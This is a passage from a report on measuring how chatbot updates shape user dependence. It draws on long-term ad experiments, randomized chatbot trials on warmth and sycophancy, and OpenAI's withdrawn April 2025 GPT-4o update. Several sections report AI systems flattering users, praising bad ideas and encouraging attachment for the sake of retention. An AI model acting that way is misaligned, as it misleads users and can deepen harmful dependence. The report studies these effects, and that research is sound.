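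The small chance of a real offer gives people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who wants $40 to give up Facebook for a month gains nothing by accepting $30, because she might then have to decide whether to go through with a bad deal.

Each person answers yes or no to a single price, so the researchers had to estimate the typical valuation from the whole group's answers. For each group, they fitted a curve for the probability that someone refuses a price p:

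P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln p)).

The coefficient b is negative because fewer people refuse higher offers. Half of the group refuses when a + b ln p = 0, so the median valuation is p = e^(−a/b).

The median valuation of Facebook was $31.95 a month for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. The difference of $0.91 wasn't statistically significant, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from $3.06 less with ads to $1.25 more. The minimum detectable effect was $3.18, or about 10 percent of the median. Ads therefore seem to have little effect on how much the typical user values Facebook, either because they don't bother people much or because useful ads make up for annoying ones.

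In the week before the survey, people with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook than people without ads, a difference far too large to be chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may draw people away from the site. Someone who clicks on an ad for shoes and buys a pair spends less time on Facebook, but may be happy to have done so. A company that measured success by time spent would conclude that ads made Facebook 9.4 percent worse, while the best estimate from the valuations is a loss of less than 3 percent.

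The survey detected no loss in the value of Facebook, but it couldn't quite rule out that value had fallen in proportion to time spent. In that case, ads would have reduced value by 9.4 percent of $31.95, or $3.00, which is just inside the confidence interval.

Differences between users are some further reason not to treat time spent as a measure of value. Slides on the study by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that, in the no-ads group, the median valuation was $20.96 among the third of people who spent the least time on Facebook and $40.47 among the third who spent the most. The heaviest users valued it about twice as much, though they presumably spent many times as long on it. The 2024 paper also cites earlier research that found only a weak correlation between time spent and value.

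The experiment ran for nine years, which gave the effects of ads plenty of time to develop but did not make the two-week survey more precise, because precision depended on how many people answered. According to the 2025 version by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, Meta sent invitations to 9.6 million users. About 1.2 million saw them, 109,000 started the survey and 53,166 answered the question about money. The researchers later excluded 83 of those who answered because of faulty records. Halving the minimum detectable effect would have taken four times as many answers, or about 38 million invitations at the same response rate.

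The small no-ads group was the main limit on the study's precision. It gave only 13,449 answers, compared with 39,717 from people with ads. If answers vary equally in both groups, the no-ads group contributes about three quarters of the variance in the estimated difference between them. Surveying an unlimited number of people with ads would have lowered the minimum detectable effect only from $3.18 to about $2.75.

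The question itself also limited precision, because a yes or no to one price reveals little about how much a person values Facebook. A questionnaire with graded scores gets more out of each respondent. For two groups of these sizes, the minimum detectable effect on an average score is

2.8 × √(1/13,449 + 1/39,717) ≈ 0.028 SD.

That is about half the 0.06 SD that built up over a year in the twelve-update example. A survey of this size could detect a fairly small average change in a dependence score, as long as the respondents were representative of their groups.

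That is a difficult condition to meet. The response rate was 3.1 percent in the no-ads group and 2.4 percent in the group with ads. The researchers weighted the answers to match each group's known characteristics, but weighting can't correct for differences that Meta doesn't record. They also surveyed only people who had used Facebook in the past month. If ads had driven away the people who hated them most, the survey would understate the harm from ads.

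Collis and colleagues say that people in the two samples had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time, which suggests that ads hadn't driven many people away. The newest third of users valued Facebook $2.29 less with ads than without, while the longest-standing third valued it $1.64 more. One would expect this pattern if people who dislike ads gradually leave, but both confidence intervals include zero, so it may well be due to chance.

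A median also gives little information about people at the extremes. About 24 percent of users wanted more than $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and 19 percent would have done it for less than $5. If ads had seriously harmed 2 percent of users, the median might hardly have moved.

Like retention, the valuation question doesn't distinguish dependence from benefit. Someone who can't bear to be without Facebook will ask for a lot of money to give it up, and so will someone who gets a great deal out of it.

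### Lost identifiers, dropouts and mixed exposure

Long experiments have problems that short ones mostly avoid. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues at Microsoft, 2016) discusses unstable cookies, the related problems of survivorship and selection bias, and trends that people think they see in the data. The researchers warn that these problems may affect a long experiment's result more than the new version does.

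A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a person's browser to recognize it later. Google's ad experiments assigned cookies to groups, because many people search without logging in. But people delete cookies, and some browsers delete them automatically. If 20 percent of cookies disappeared each month, about half would be left after three months and 7 percent after a year. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* explains that the users who keep their cookies become less and less representative of everyone else.

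A person who deletes her cookies also looks like a new user when she comes back, and the company may put her in the other group. The same can happen when she uses two browsers. Suppose each person uses two browsers equally, half of all cookies get the new version, and using it everywhere would raise clicks by 4 percent. If learning depends on how often people see each version, the experiment would find an effect of only 2 percent. Owners of new-version cookies see the new version 75 percent of the time on average, because their other browser has an even chance of getting it too. Owners of old-version cookies see it 25 percent of the time, so the experiment measures the effect of half the intended difference in exposure. With three equally used browsers per person, it would measure the effect of a third.

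Hohnhold and colleagues considered whether peculiarities of long-lived cookies could explain their results and thought it unlikely. They ran checks in which no effect should have appeared, and confirmed that larger changes had larger effects. They also pointed out that ad quality predicted what users learned, which would be a strange coincidence if the learning were only an artifact of the cookies.

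Pandora and Facebook both assigned accounts instead of cookies, which solves much of the problem, but people may still get both versions. Pandora changed the ads only in its mobile app, which accounted for about 80 percent of listening, so people who also listened on the website got the usual ads there. Goli and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the measured effect somewhat too small. In other experiments, a person with separate accounts for work and home could also get both versions.

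People in one experimental group can also affect people in another. Goli and colleagues thought this effect was negligible at Pandora, since listeners rarely compare how many ads they hear. It's harder to dismiss on a social network, because someone in Facebook's no-ads group still reads posts by friends who see ads and by businesses that buy them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of removing ads for one person while everyone else still sees them. Removing ads for everyone would change the product itself, so the effect could be different.

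Dropout is perhaps the most serious problem for a study of dependence. Only 14.1 million of Pandora's 34.4 million listeners were still active in the final month. This didn't spoil the main result, because the researchers could count people who had left as listening for zero hours and include them in the average. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend the same approach for clicks, time and money. It doesn't work for a questionnaire about dependence, because a person who has stopped using a chatbot can't be assumed to score zero. She may have switched to a competitor and become just as dependent on that.

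Leaving such people out can noticeably distort the average. If a new version makes another 2 percent of users quit, and all of them are casual users who score 1 SD below average, the remaining users' average score will rise by 0.02 SD, a third of the yearly increase in the twelve-update example.

A company can check for unequal dropout by counting how many people are still active in each group. If it assigned 100,000 people to each version, and after ten weeks 52,000 are active in one group and 50,000 in the other, the gap is about nine standard errors, too large to plausibly be chance. The remaining groups are then no longer comparable, but the count doesn't show how the people who left would have answered, so the company has to find them and ask.

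### From ads to conversation

Much of the method used to study ads also applies to chatbots. Pandora's misleading estimates show the risk of comparing light and heavy users, because exposure depends partly on a person's own behavior. This is even more true of chatbots, whose users choose what to talk about and for how long. A study of dependence should therefore compare people by the version the company assigned them, regardless of how much they used it.

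The results apply less well to chatbots. Pandora could plot listening against ads per hour, and its nine groups fell close to a straight line. Versions of an assistant can't be placed on a similar scale, because an update can change tone, accuracy and memory all at once. Google's models could predict the effects of better or worse ads but did poorly at predicting the effects of changes to the page design, and giving an assistant a new personality seems closer to a redesign than to adding an ad.

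People also mostly put up with ads to get something else, and when a company shows too many, they click less or leave. This is why Google could halve its mobile ads and say that both users and the business benefited. The outcome was similar for Facebook's notifications. Dependence might not correct itself this way, because dependent users tend to keep coming back.

The ad experiments don't show how long a chatbot experiment should last, either. Google's studies usually took three months, while the effect on listening at Pandora took more than a year to level off. The effect on subscriptions among the same listeners leveled off in less than half that time. A company studying dependence would have to measure it repeatedly and continue the experiment until the difference between the groups stopped growing.

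## Randomized trials of chatbots lasting weeks

The ad experiments ran for months or years, but they measured clicks, visits and listening time. Chatbot researchers have measured loneliness and attachment directly, in randomized trials lasting two to five weeks. The largest of these tested the effects of making a chatbot behave more like a friend.

### Five strengths of friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, varied how much the chatbot showed relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have personal experiences and showing an interest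 in the user's life.

To control this behavior precisely, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. From thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, the researchers worked out a list of numbers, v, that makes warm replies more likely when added to the model's own numbers, h, at one layer. Subtracting v makes cold replies more likely. The model then works with

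h + λv

instead of h, and λ (lambda) sets the strength.

Each participant got one of five strengths at random, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the unmodified model) to +1 (warmest), and kept it all month. The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about emotional and personal matters and the other half to debate UK policy. Half of the participants got a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most outcomes.

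A system prompt could have produced similar personalities, but participants could have changed them by asking the chatbot to act differently. When simulated users asked for a different style, friendliness shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale in prompted models and by less than 0.25 points in the steered model.

But increasing the vector's strength from −1.5 to +1.5 also raised the model's average sycophancy score from 36.9 to 88.6 percent in tests outside the trial. The trial therefore measured the effects of friendliness and flattery together.

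Most of the study's comparisons are between the two warm versions and the two cold ones, and that difference is probably much bigger than one update would make. The median model released in 2025, when models were becoming friendlier, corresponded to a strength of about 0.28.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Dependence on a chatbot involves a similar gap between wanting and liking.

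After each conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and half from people growing fonder of the cold ones.

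In the notation used for short tests, the immediate effect was 11 points and user learning was −7 points after four weeks. This decline is a novelty effect, a response that fades as people get used to something. A company that relied on first-day ratings would overestimate how engaging people would find the warm versions a month later. The warm versions were also no more helpful, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

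To track wanting, the researchers asked people every Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, a measure they call separation distress. On average it was 6.0 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week across the whole trial, and faster with the warm versions, even as those versions lost some of their appeal. The reported slopes imply that the gap between warm and cold widened by about 2.7 points between the first week and the last.

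This is the best experimental evidence so far of wanting and liking diverging in chatbot users. However, most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so they may have been reacting to the end of the study. The faster rise with the warm versions was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). A trial that ran several weeks longer could show whether distress builds up steadily.

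Other outcomes changed at different speeds. Participants with warm versions saw the chatbot as 14.5 points closer to a friend than a tool, and this difference had formed by the end of the first week. Participants in every group felt less understood by the chatbot over the month, and this decline was faster with the warm versions.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend for feeling understood. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People felt slightly more understood over time by the sycophantic and neutral versions, and the increase was steeper for the sycophantic one, even though neither version remembered past conversations.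 The topics may explain part of the disagreement between the trials, since half of the UK participants were arguing about government policy.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a friendliness strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. If the same curve applies to commercial assistants, the median 2025 model was still below the peak. Successive updates that each made an assistant a little warmer could increase attachment at first and reduce it later, so their effects wouldn't be additive.

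### The dependency profile

Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each participant, since averages can obscure differences between people. They classified 23.0 percent as showing signs of dependency, meaning that liking for the chatbot fell over the month while separation distress rose. Both measures rose for 45.2 percent of participants and fell for 18.1 percent. For the remaining 13.8 percent, liking rose while separation distress fell.

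Roughly 25 percent of people who got a warm version showed the dependency profile, compared with 21 percent of those who got a cold one. The difference, about 4.3 percentage points, is equivalent to one additional person with the profile for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. When people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version were compared with people who debated policy with a cold one, the difference was one additional person for every 11.

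The profile is a much weaker condition than it sounds because it depends only on the direction of each trend. A participant whose liking falls from 80 to 75 while his distress rises from 40 to 42 fits it, although he still likes the chatbot a lot. The novelty effect also partly explains the difference between the warm and cold versions. Liking tended to fall with the warm versions and rise with the cold ones, so more people would fit the profile with a warm version even if distress rose equally in both groups.

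The statistical evidence is modest too. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can only detect an increase, and got p = 0.025. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05. The one-in-11 result is stronger (p = 0.002), but it combines the effects of the chatbot's personality and the topic.

### Loneliness and wellbeing

Greater attachment might not be a concern if people benefited from a friendly chatbot. Kirk and colleagues therefore measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the trial, and combined the answers into two scores.

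Warm versions made no difference to emotional health compared with cold ones (0.00 SD, 95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimated effect on social health was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average benefit or harm within a month. The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over time.

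People who spent the month discussing their emotions ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who debated policy. The emotional conversations may not have done harm, because compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the policy group looked better off and the emotional group looked about the same. But that comparison wasn't randomized.

Two trials with groups that didn't use a chatbot also found that chatbots had little effect on loneliness. At the University of British Columbia (UBC), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only texting a person reduced loneliness, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.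 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that texting a person reduced loneliness by about nine percent.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, Princeton, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

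The lack of a difference in the Princeton trial isn't strong evidence that Replika has no effect. Only 155 people finished, about half in each group, so the minimum detectable effect in a simple comparison of average scores was about 0.45 SD. That is nine times the margin on either side of zero in the UK result for emotional health.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that after three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one (a difference of 0.20 SD). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The neutral group's preference for people was 0.37 points larger on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD).

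The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the change was in how they felt about those interactions. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and lasted throughout the trial, so the change doesn't seem to have built up slowly. A shorter test could have detected the shift if the company had asked about it.

### Taking the chatbot away

Most trials ask people to use a chatbot, but many people already use one, and researchers can learn more from them by taking it away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States, run between May and July 2026.

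The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of popular assistants and checked ChatGPT's list of recent conversations to detect its use on other devices. The control group's one day without AI made the two groups' experiences more alike and gave its members less reason to drop out.

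Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SD. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person, and its lead in daily social interactions grew during the two weeks. Some participants said they had asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. Participants didn't report working longer hours, and their mood and general wellbeing didn't change measurably.

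The study found this even though 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only 3.2 percent of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. An assistant may therefore affect people's social lives even if they never treat it as a friend, and a test of emotional attachment alone wouldn't detect this.

The effect was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used it. This is the closest any of the trials comes to evidence about years of use. One explanation is that ChatGPT slowly replaces small requests to other people, so long-term users have more contact to regain. But people chose when to start using ChatGPT, so early adopters may have been different to begin with, for example because they worked alone more.

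The trial also has problems with dropout and selection. In the fourteen-day group, 85.9 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74.3 percent in the one-day group. People who gave up AI for the full two weeks received an $80 bonus, while the control group's bonus was $5.71, which may explain the gap. The researchers got similar results after weighting the data to account for dropout. But they accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and they couldn't correct for that. This requirement probably excluded the users most dependent on ChatGPT.

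### Heavy users and assigned versions

The best-known trial of ChatGPT and loneliness shows why randomized results should be distinguished from other results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on chatbots and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

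People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk. A woman whose partner moved out in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for her starting score wouldn't account for this, so her loneliness would look like an effect of the chatbot.

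The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people randomly assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to type. However, that analysis adjusted for daily use, which was affected by the version people were assigned. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who typed. Adjusting for use may therefore mean comparing an average user of the engaging voice with an unusually keen user of the text version, because both spend about six minutes a day. This undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

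In the revised paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the four outcomes. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across all conditions during the trial, but every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused the declines.

Low dependence at the start may also have made any effect harder to find. After one week, participants averaged 1.45 on a five-point dependence scale, close to the lowest possible score. If only a few people in each group become more dependent in a month, the group averages will barely change.

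### What people do when the trial ends

These trials paid participants, so their return is weak evidence of how much they wanted to use the chatbots. Researchers can learn more from what people do after the payments stop.

Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. The payment was fixed, so participants weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took. The 44 percent who said goodbye had reported more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 points compared with 35.9).

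People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm versions, but those with the coldest version also did so often, so the overall difference between warm and cold versions wasn't significant. Some of the goodbyes were probably just polite.

To see what repeated use adds, the researchers ran a separate study in which 1,506 people had one session with the chatbot. About a month later, 86.5 percent of them completed a follow-up survey. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of use as after a single session. Unlike in Google's comparison of long-term users with a one-day group, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations and finish it may be friendlier to chatbots anyway.

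Each study randomly assigned its participants to the different versions. After a month of use, the warm versions had raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points compared with the cold ones. In the single-session study, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and not significant, so one conversation apparently doesn't have the same lasting effect.

The Princeton trial suggests caution about treating intentions as a guide to behavior. Four weeks after it ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked people whether they had continued with their assigned activity, and 65 people from each group answered. In the chatbot group, 22 percent had used the chatbot again, and six people were still using it. In the word-game group, 62 percent had played again, and 26 people were still playing.

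So Replika was less habit-forming than the *New York Times* puzzles, at least for people who hadn't sought out a companion. This counts against the idea that three weeks with a companion chatbot will get most people hooked. It doesn't settle the question of dependence, since someone can play a crossword every day without needing it, and six people are too few to study. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used chatbots for social and emotional purposes and 60 used AI as usual. The first group became more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them.

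### Attachment, addiction or neither

Psychologists disagree about what to call these bonds. Dolan (December 2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, reported on a critical review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the evidence did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

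The reviewers define attachment and addiction strictly. Attachment, in attachment theory, means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them when upset, exploring the world more confidently because of them, and suffering when separated from them. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Someone who uses a chatbot for reassurance every evening doesn't necessarily meet either definition. The reviewers had lost their original search records and had to reconstruct the list of studies, which they don't claim is complete.

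Others think addiction is the right word. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish addiction to escapist roleplay, to artificial companions and to endless searches for information. The psychiatrist Tamás Treuer and the psychologist Adrienne Incze also favor an addiction framework. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026), they argue that intensive use may destabilize some vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

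The trials can't settle this argument. Separation distress is only one of the four signs of attachment, and the UK trial measured it with a single question. None of the trials showed that a chatbot made people lose control of their use. Kirk and colleagues don't call their result addiction, and they suggest that heavy use may do harm mainly by displacing healthier activities.

A company can act on the results before psychologists agree on whether they show addiction. An update matters either way if it leaves people enjoying an assistant less but finding it harder to give up, or less satisfied with their friends. By the time there was proof of addiction, some users would have come to serious harm.

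The dispute affects what a company should measure. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers have mostly adapted dependence scales from work on phones and social media or written their own. Some of these scales may mix emotional dependence with practical reliance. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* warns against automatically reading a high dependence score as addiction or harm, and treats dependence separately from daily use. A useful questionnaire would therefore ask separately about pleasure, benefit, distress and loss of control.

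### Effect sizes and the limits of paid trials

The table gives the main randomized results. Points are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | Engagement +11 points at first, +4 by session 20; separation distress +6.0 points; dependency profile about +4.3 percentage points; emotional health 0.00 SD; social health +0.04 SD (not significant) |
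| Kirk and colleagues | The same people | Emotional or political topics | Emotional health −0.06 SD |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Preference for human advice −0.19 SD; social satisfaction −0.20 SD; time with others −0.03 SD (not significant) |
| Fang and colleagues | 981, 28 days | Voice or text, and type of topic | No significant effect on loneliness, socializing, dependence or problematic use |
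| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | Fourteen days or one day without AI | Loneliness −0.10 SD, and −0.16 SD two weeks later |
| UBC | 296, two weeks | Chatbot or journal | No difference in loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, 21 days | Replika or word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |

Most of the measurable effects on people's social lives and feelings were between 0.05 and 0.20 SD. They came from strong contrasts, such as a flattering chatbot versus a neutral one, or AI versus no AI. An assistant and its next update are likely to differ less.

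Participants in these trials also used the chatbots differently from ordinary users. They were paid and had to talk for ten minutes, often about a topic from a list, while an ordinary user might open the app at two in the morning because she can't sleep and stay for an hour. Trials that limit or prescribe use can't show whether a friendlier assistant would gradually lead her to have more of these late-night conversations.

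People who already have an AI companion may respond differently from those who try one for a study. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 companion users talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their views of it had moved toward their views of their own companions. This suggests that a short study can reproduce some features of an established relationship, but also that people bring habits from one chatbot to the next. The study had no random assignment, so it can't show which effects each chatbot caused.

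Researchers can observe real companion users for longer, but self-selection then becomes a problem again. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 users and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. Users who interacted more intensively at the start were also more likely to still be using the chatbot later. The companionship could have lowered wellbeing, or people whose lives were already getting worse could have been more likely to keep using their companions.

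In the trials that compared versions, researchers also kept each person's version fixed. This makes user learning easier to measure but leaves out assistant drift. The trials can show how people respond to one chatbot over a month, but not what happens when the company changes it every five weeks.

The short duration of these trials is their hardest limitation to overcome. At Pandora, the response to extra ads followed a curve with a time constant, s, of four or five months. If a chatbot's effect on emotional health grew from zero with an s of 20 weeks, a four-week trial would capture only about 18 percent of it. The UK trial ruled out a difference much larger than 0.05 SD after four weeks, but at that speed, an effect of 0.05 SD, at the edge of its confidence interval, could eventually grow to 0.28 SD.

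## What the record of deployed chatbots shows

Outside those trials, companies keep changing the assistants that hundreds of millions of people use. The best-documented change that went wrong is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews by *The New York Times* with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

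The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says instead that some expert testers found the behavior slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company relied on good test results despite its testers' unease.

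The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to restore the previous version, GG, from late March.

But GG was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

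This shows the weakness of a rolling baseline. OpenAI presumably tested HH against GG, which would have measured only what HH added. After the rollback, GG looked like a return to normal, although it was part of the problem. A holdout keeping some users on January's version would have measured both steps together. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of GG with earlier versions, so it's unclear how big the first step was.

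A holdout wouldn't have helped much with HH, though, because the main failure was in what OpenAI measured. The company had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, and HH's results on the usual A/B measures were all favorable or neutral. HH might have looked like a success throughout a year-long holdout that used the same measures.

OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately didn't reveal this.

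HH is also a poor example of slow drift. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update, but the change was so obvious that users noticed it over a weekend. If OpenAI had spread the same change over ten updates, users might not have protested. The April case doesn't show whether a gradual change like that has ever happened without an outcry.

OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over bad behavior even when A/B results look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an early trial phase for users who want to give feedback. These are sensible responses to a sudden failure, but none would show how an assistant affects people over a year.

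### Selecting for retention

HH raises a more general worry about what happens if a company makes many updates and keeps only those that raise retention. Some will survive because they make the assistant more accurate or useful, and others because the assistant flatters people, ends every answer with another offer, bluffs when it should send them elsewhere, or encourages them to treat it as a friend. Real improvements are hard to make, so flattery may often be the easier way to raise retention.

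Anyone who makes this argument has to concede that the pressure is weak. An A/B test of one update yields a single yes or no, while training adjusts a model using a vast number of scored replies. Some invented numbers give an idea of the size. Suppose that each month a company releases whichever of five candidates is best for retention. The best of five is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the typical candidate. Suppose also that candidates differ in their effect on users' dependence scores by about 0.01 SD, and that this effect has a correlation of 0.2 with the effect on retention. Each choice then raises dependence by an average of

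1.16 × 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0023 SD,

which adds up to 0.028 SD over twelve updates. That is about half the increase in the earlier twelve-update example, and detecting it against a frozen version would take about 20,000 users per group. Real A/B tests measure retention imperfectly, which would weaken the selection further.

User feedback has much more influence on a model when it is used directly in training, as it was with HH. Training had already made the model sycophantic before OpenAI ran its A/B tests, so the tests did not cause the problem, though they failed to stop it.

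OpenAI watches return rates on the reasoning that people come back to a useful product. That is reasonable for most users, since someone who gets a useless explanation of her lab results has little reason to return. But dependent users may return even when the product isn't useful to them.

OpenAI has also set usage targets. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Such a goal makes it more likely that OpenAI would pick updates for their effect on retention, though it doesn't show that OpenAI picked any particular update for that reason.

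There is some evidence that users don't reward ever more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest or share money. Some consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference was only marginally significant.

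HH's success in its A/B test suggests the opposite. Both results may be right, because people want different things when they are deciding how to invest than when they are going through a breakup. In more personal conversations, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is only a correlation, and people who already plan to talk for a long time may be more likely to bring up romance.

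### Have assistants become friendlier?

Besides running their trial, Kirk and colleagues looked for a trend across the industry by giving the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They had GPT-4.1 score each reply for relationship-seeking behavior on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.21.

Because the prompts were fixed, the increase can't be due to people asking for more personal conversations. But the models came from many companies, so the trend doesn't show how any single assistant changed. The researchers also scored only one reply per prompt, which leaves out memory and long conversations.

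In Kirk and colleagues' steering experiments, raising the vector's strength by 1 raised relationship-seeking scores by 2.39 points on a similar scale. The warm and cold versions in the trial differed by an average of 1.5 in strength, or about 3.6 points, so a year of the industry trend is roughly a quarter of the difference between a warm chatbot and a cold one. If the effects were proportional, a year of the trend would add about 1.6 points out of 100 to separation distress. Kirk and colleagues found that they weren't proportional, so this is only a rough guide.

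A rise of 0.95 points over ten updates averages less than 0.1 points per update. Hardly anyone would notice a change that small, so the rise is much closer than HH to the kind of change a holdout is meant to detect.

Measurements from 2026 show no steady rise, although they concern sycophancy rather than friendliness. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 fixed messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including models that were current in September 2026. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were less one-sided than later ones, but one-sidedness showed no significant trend after 2024 (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.77).

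The two findings are compatible, because an assistant can become warmer without agreeing with people more. But steering a model toward friendliness also made it more sycophantic, so one might have expected warmth and sycophancy to rise together.

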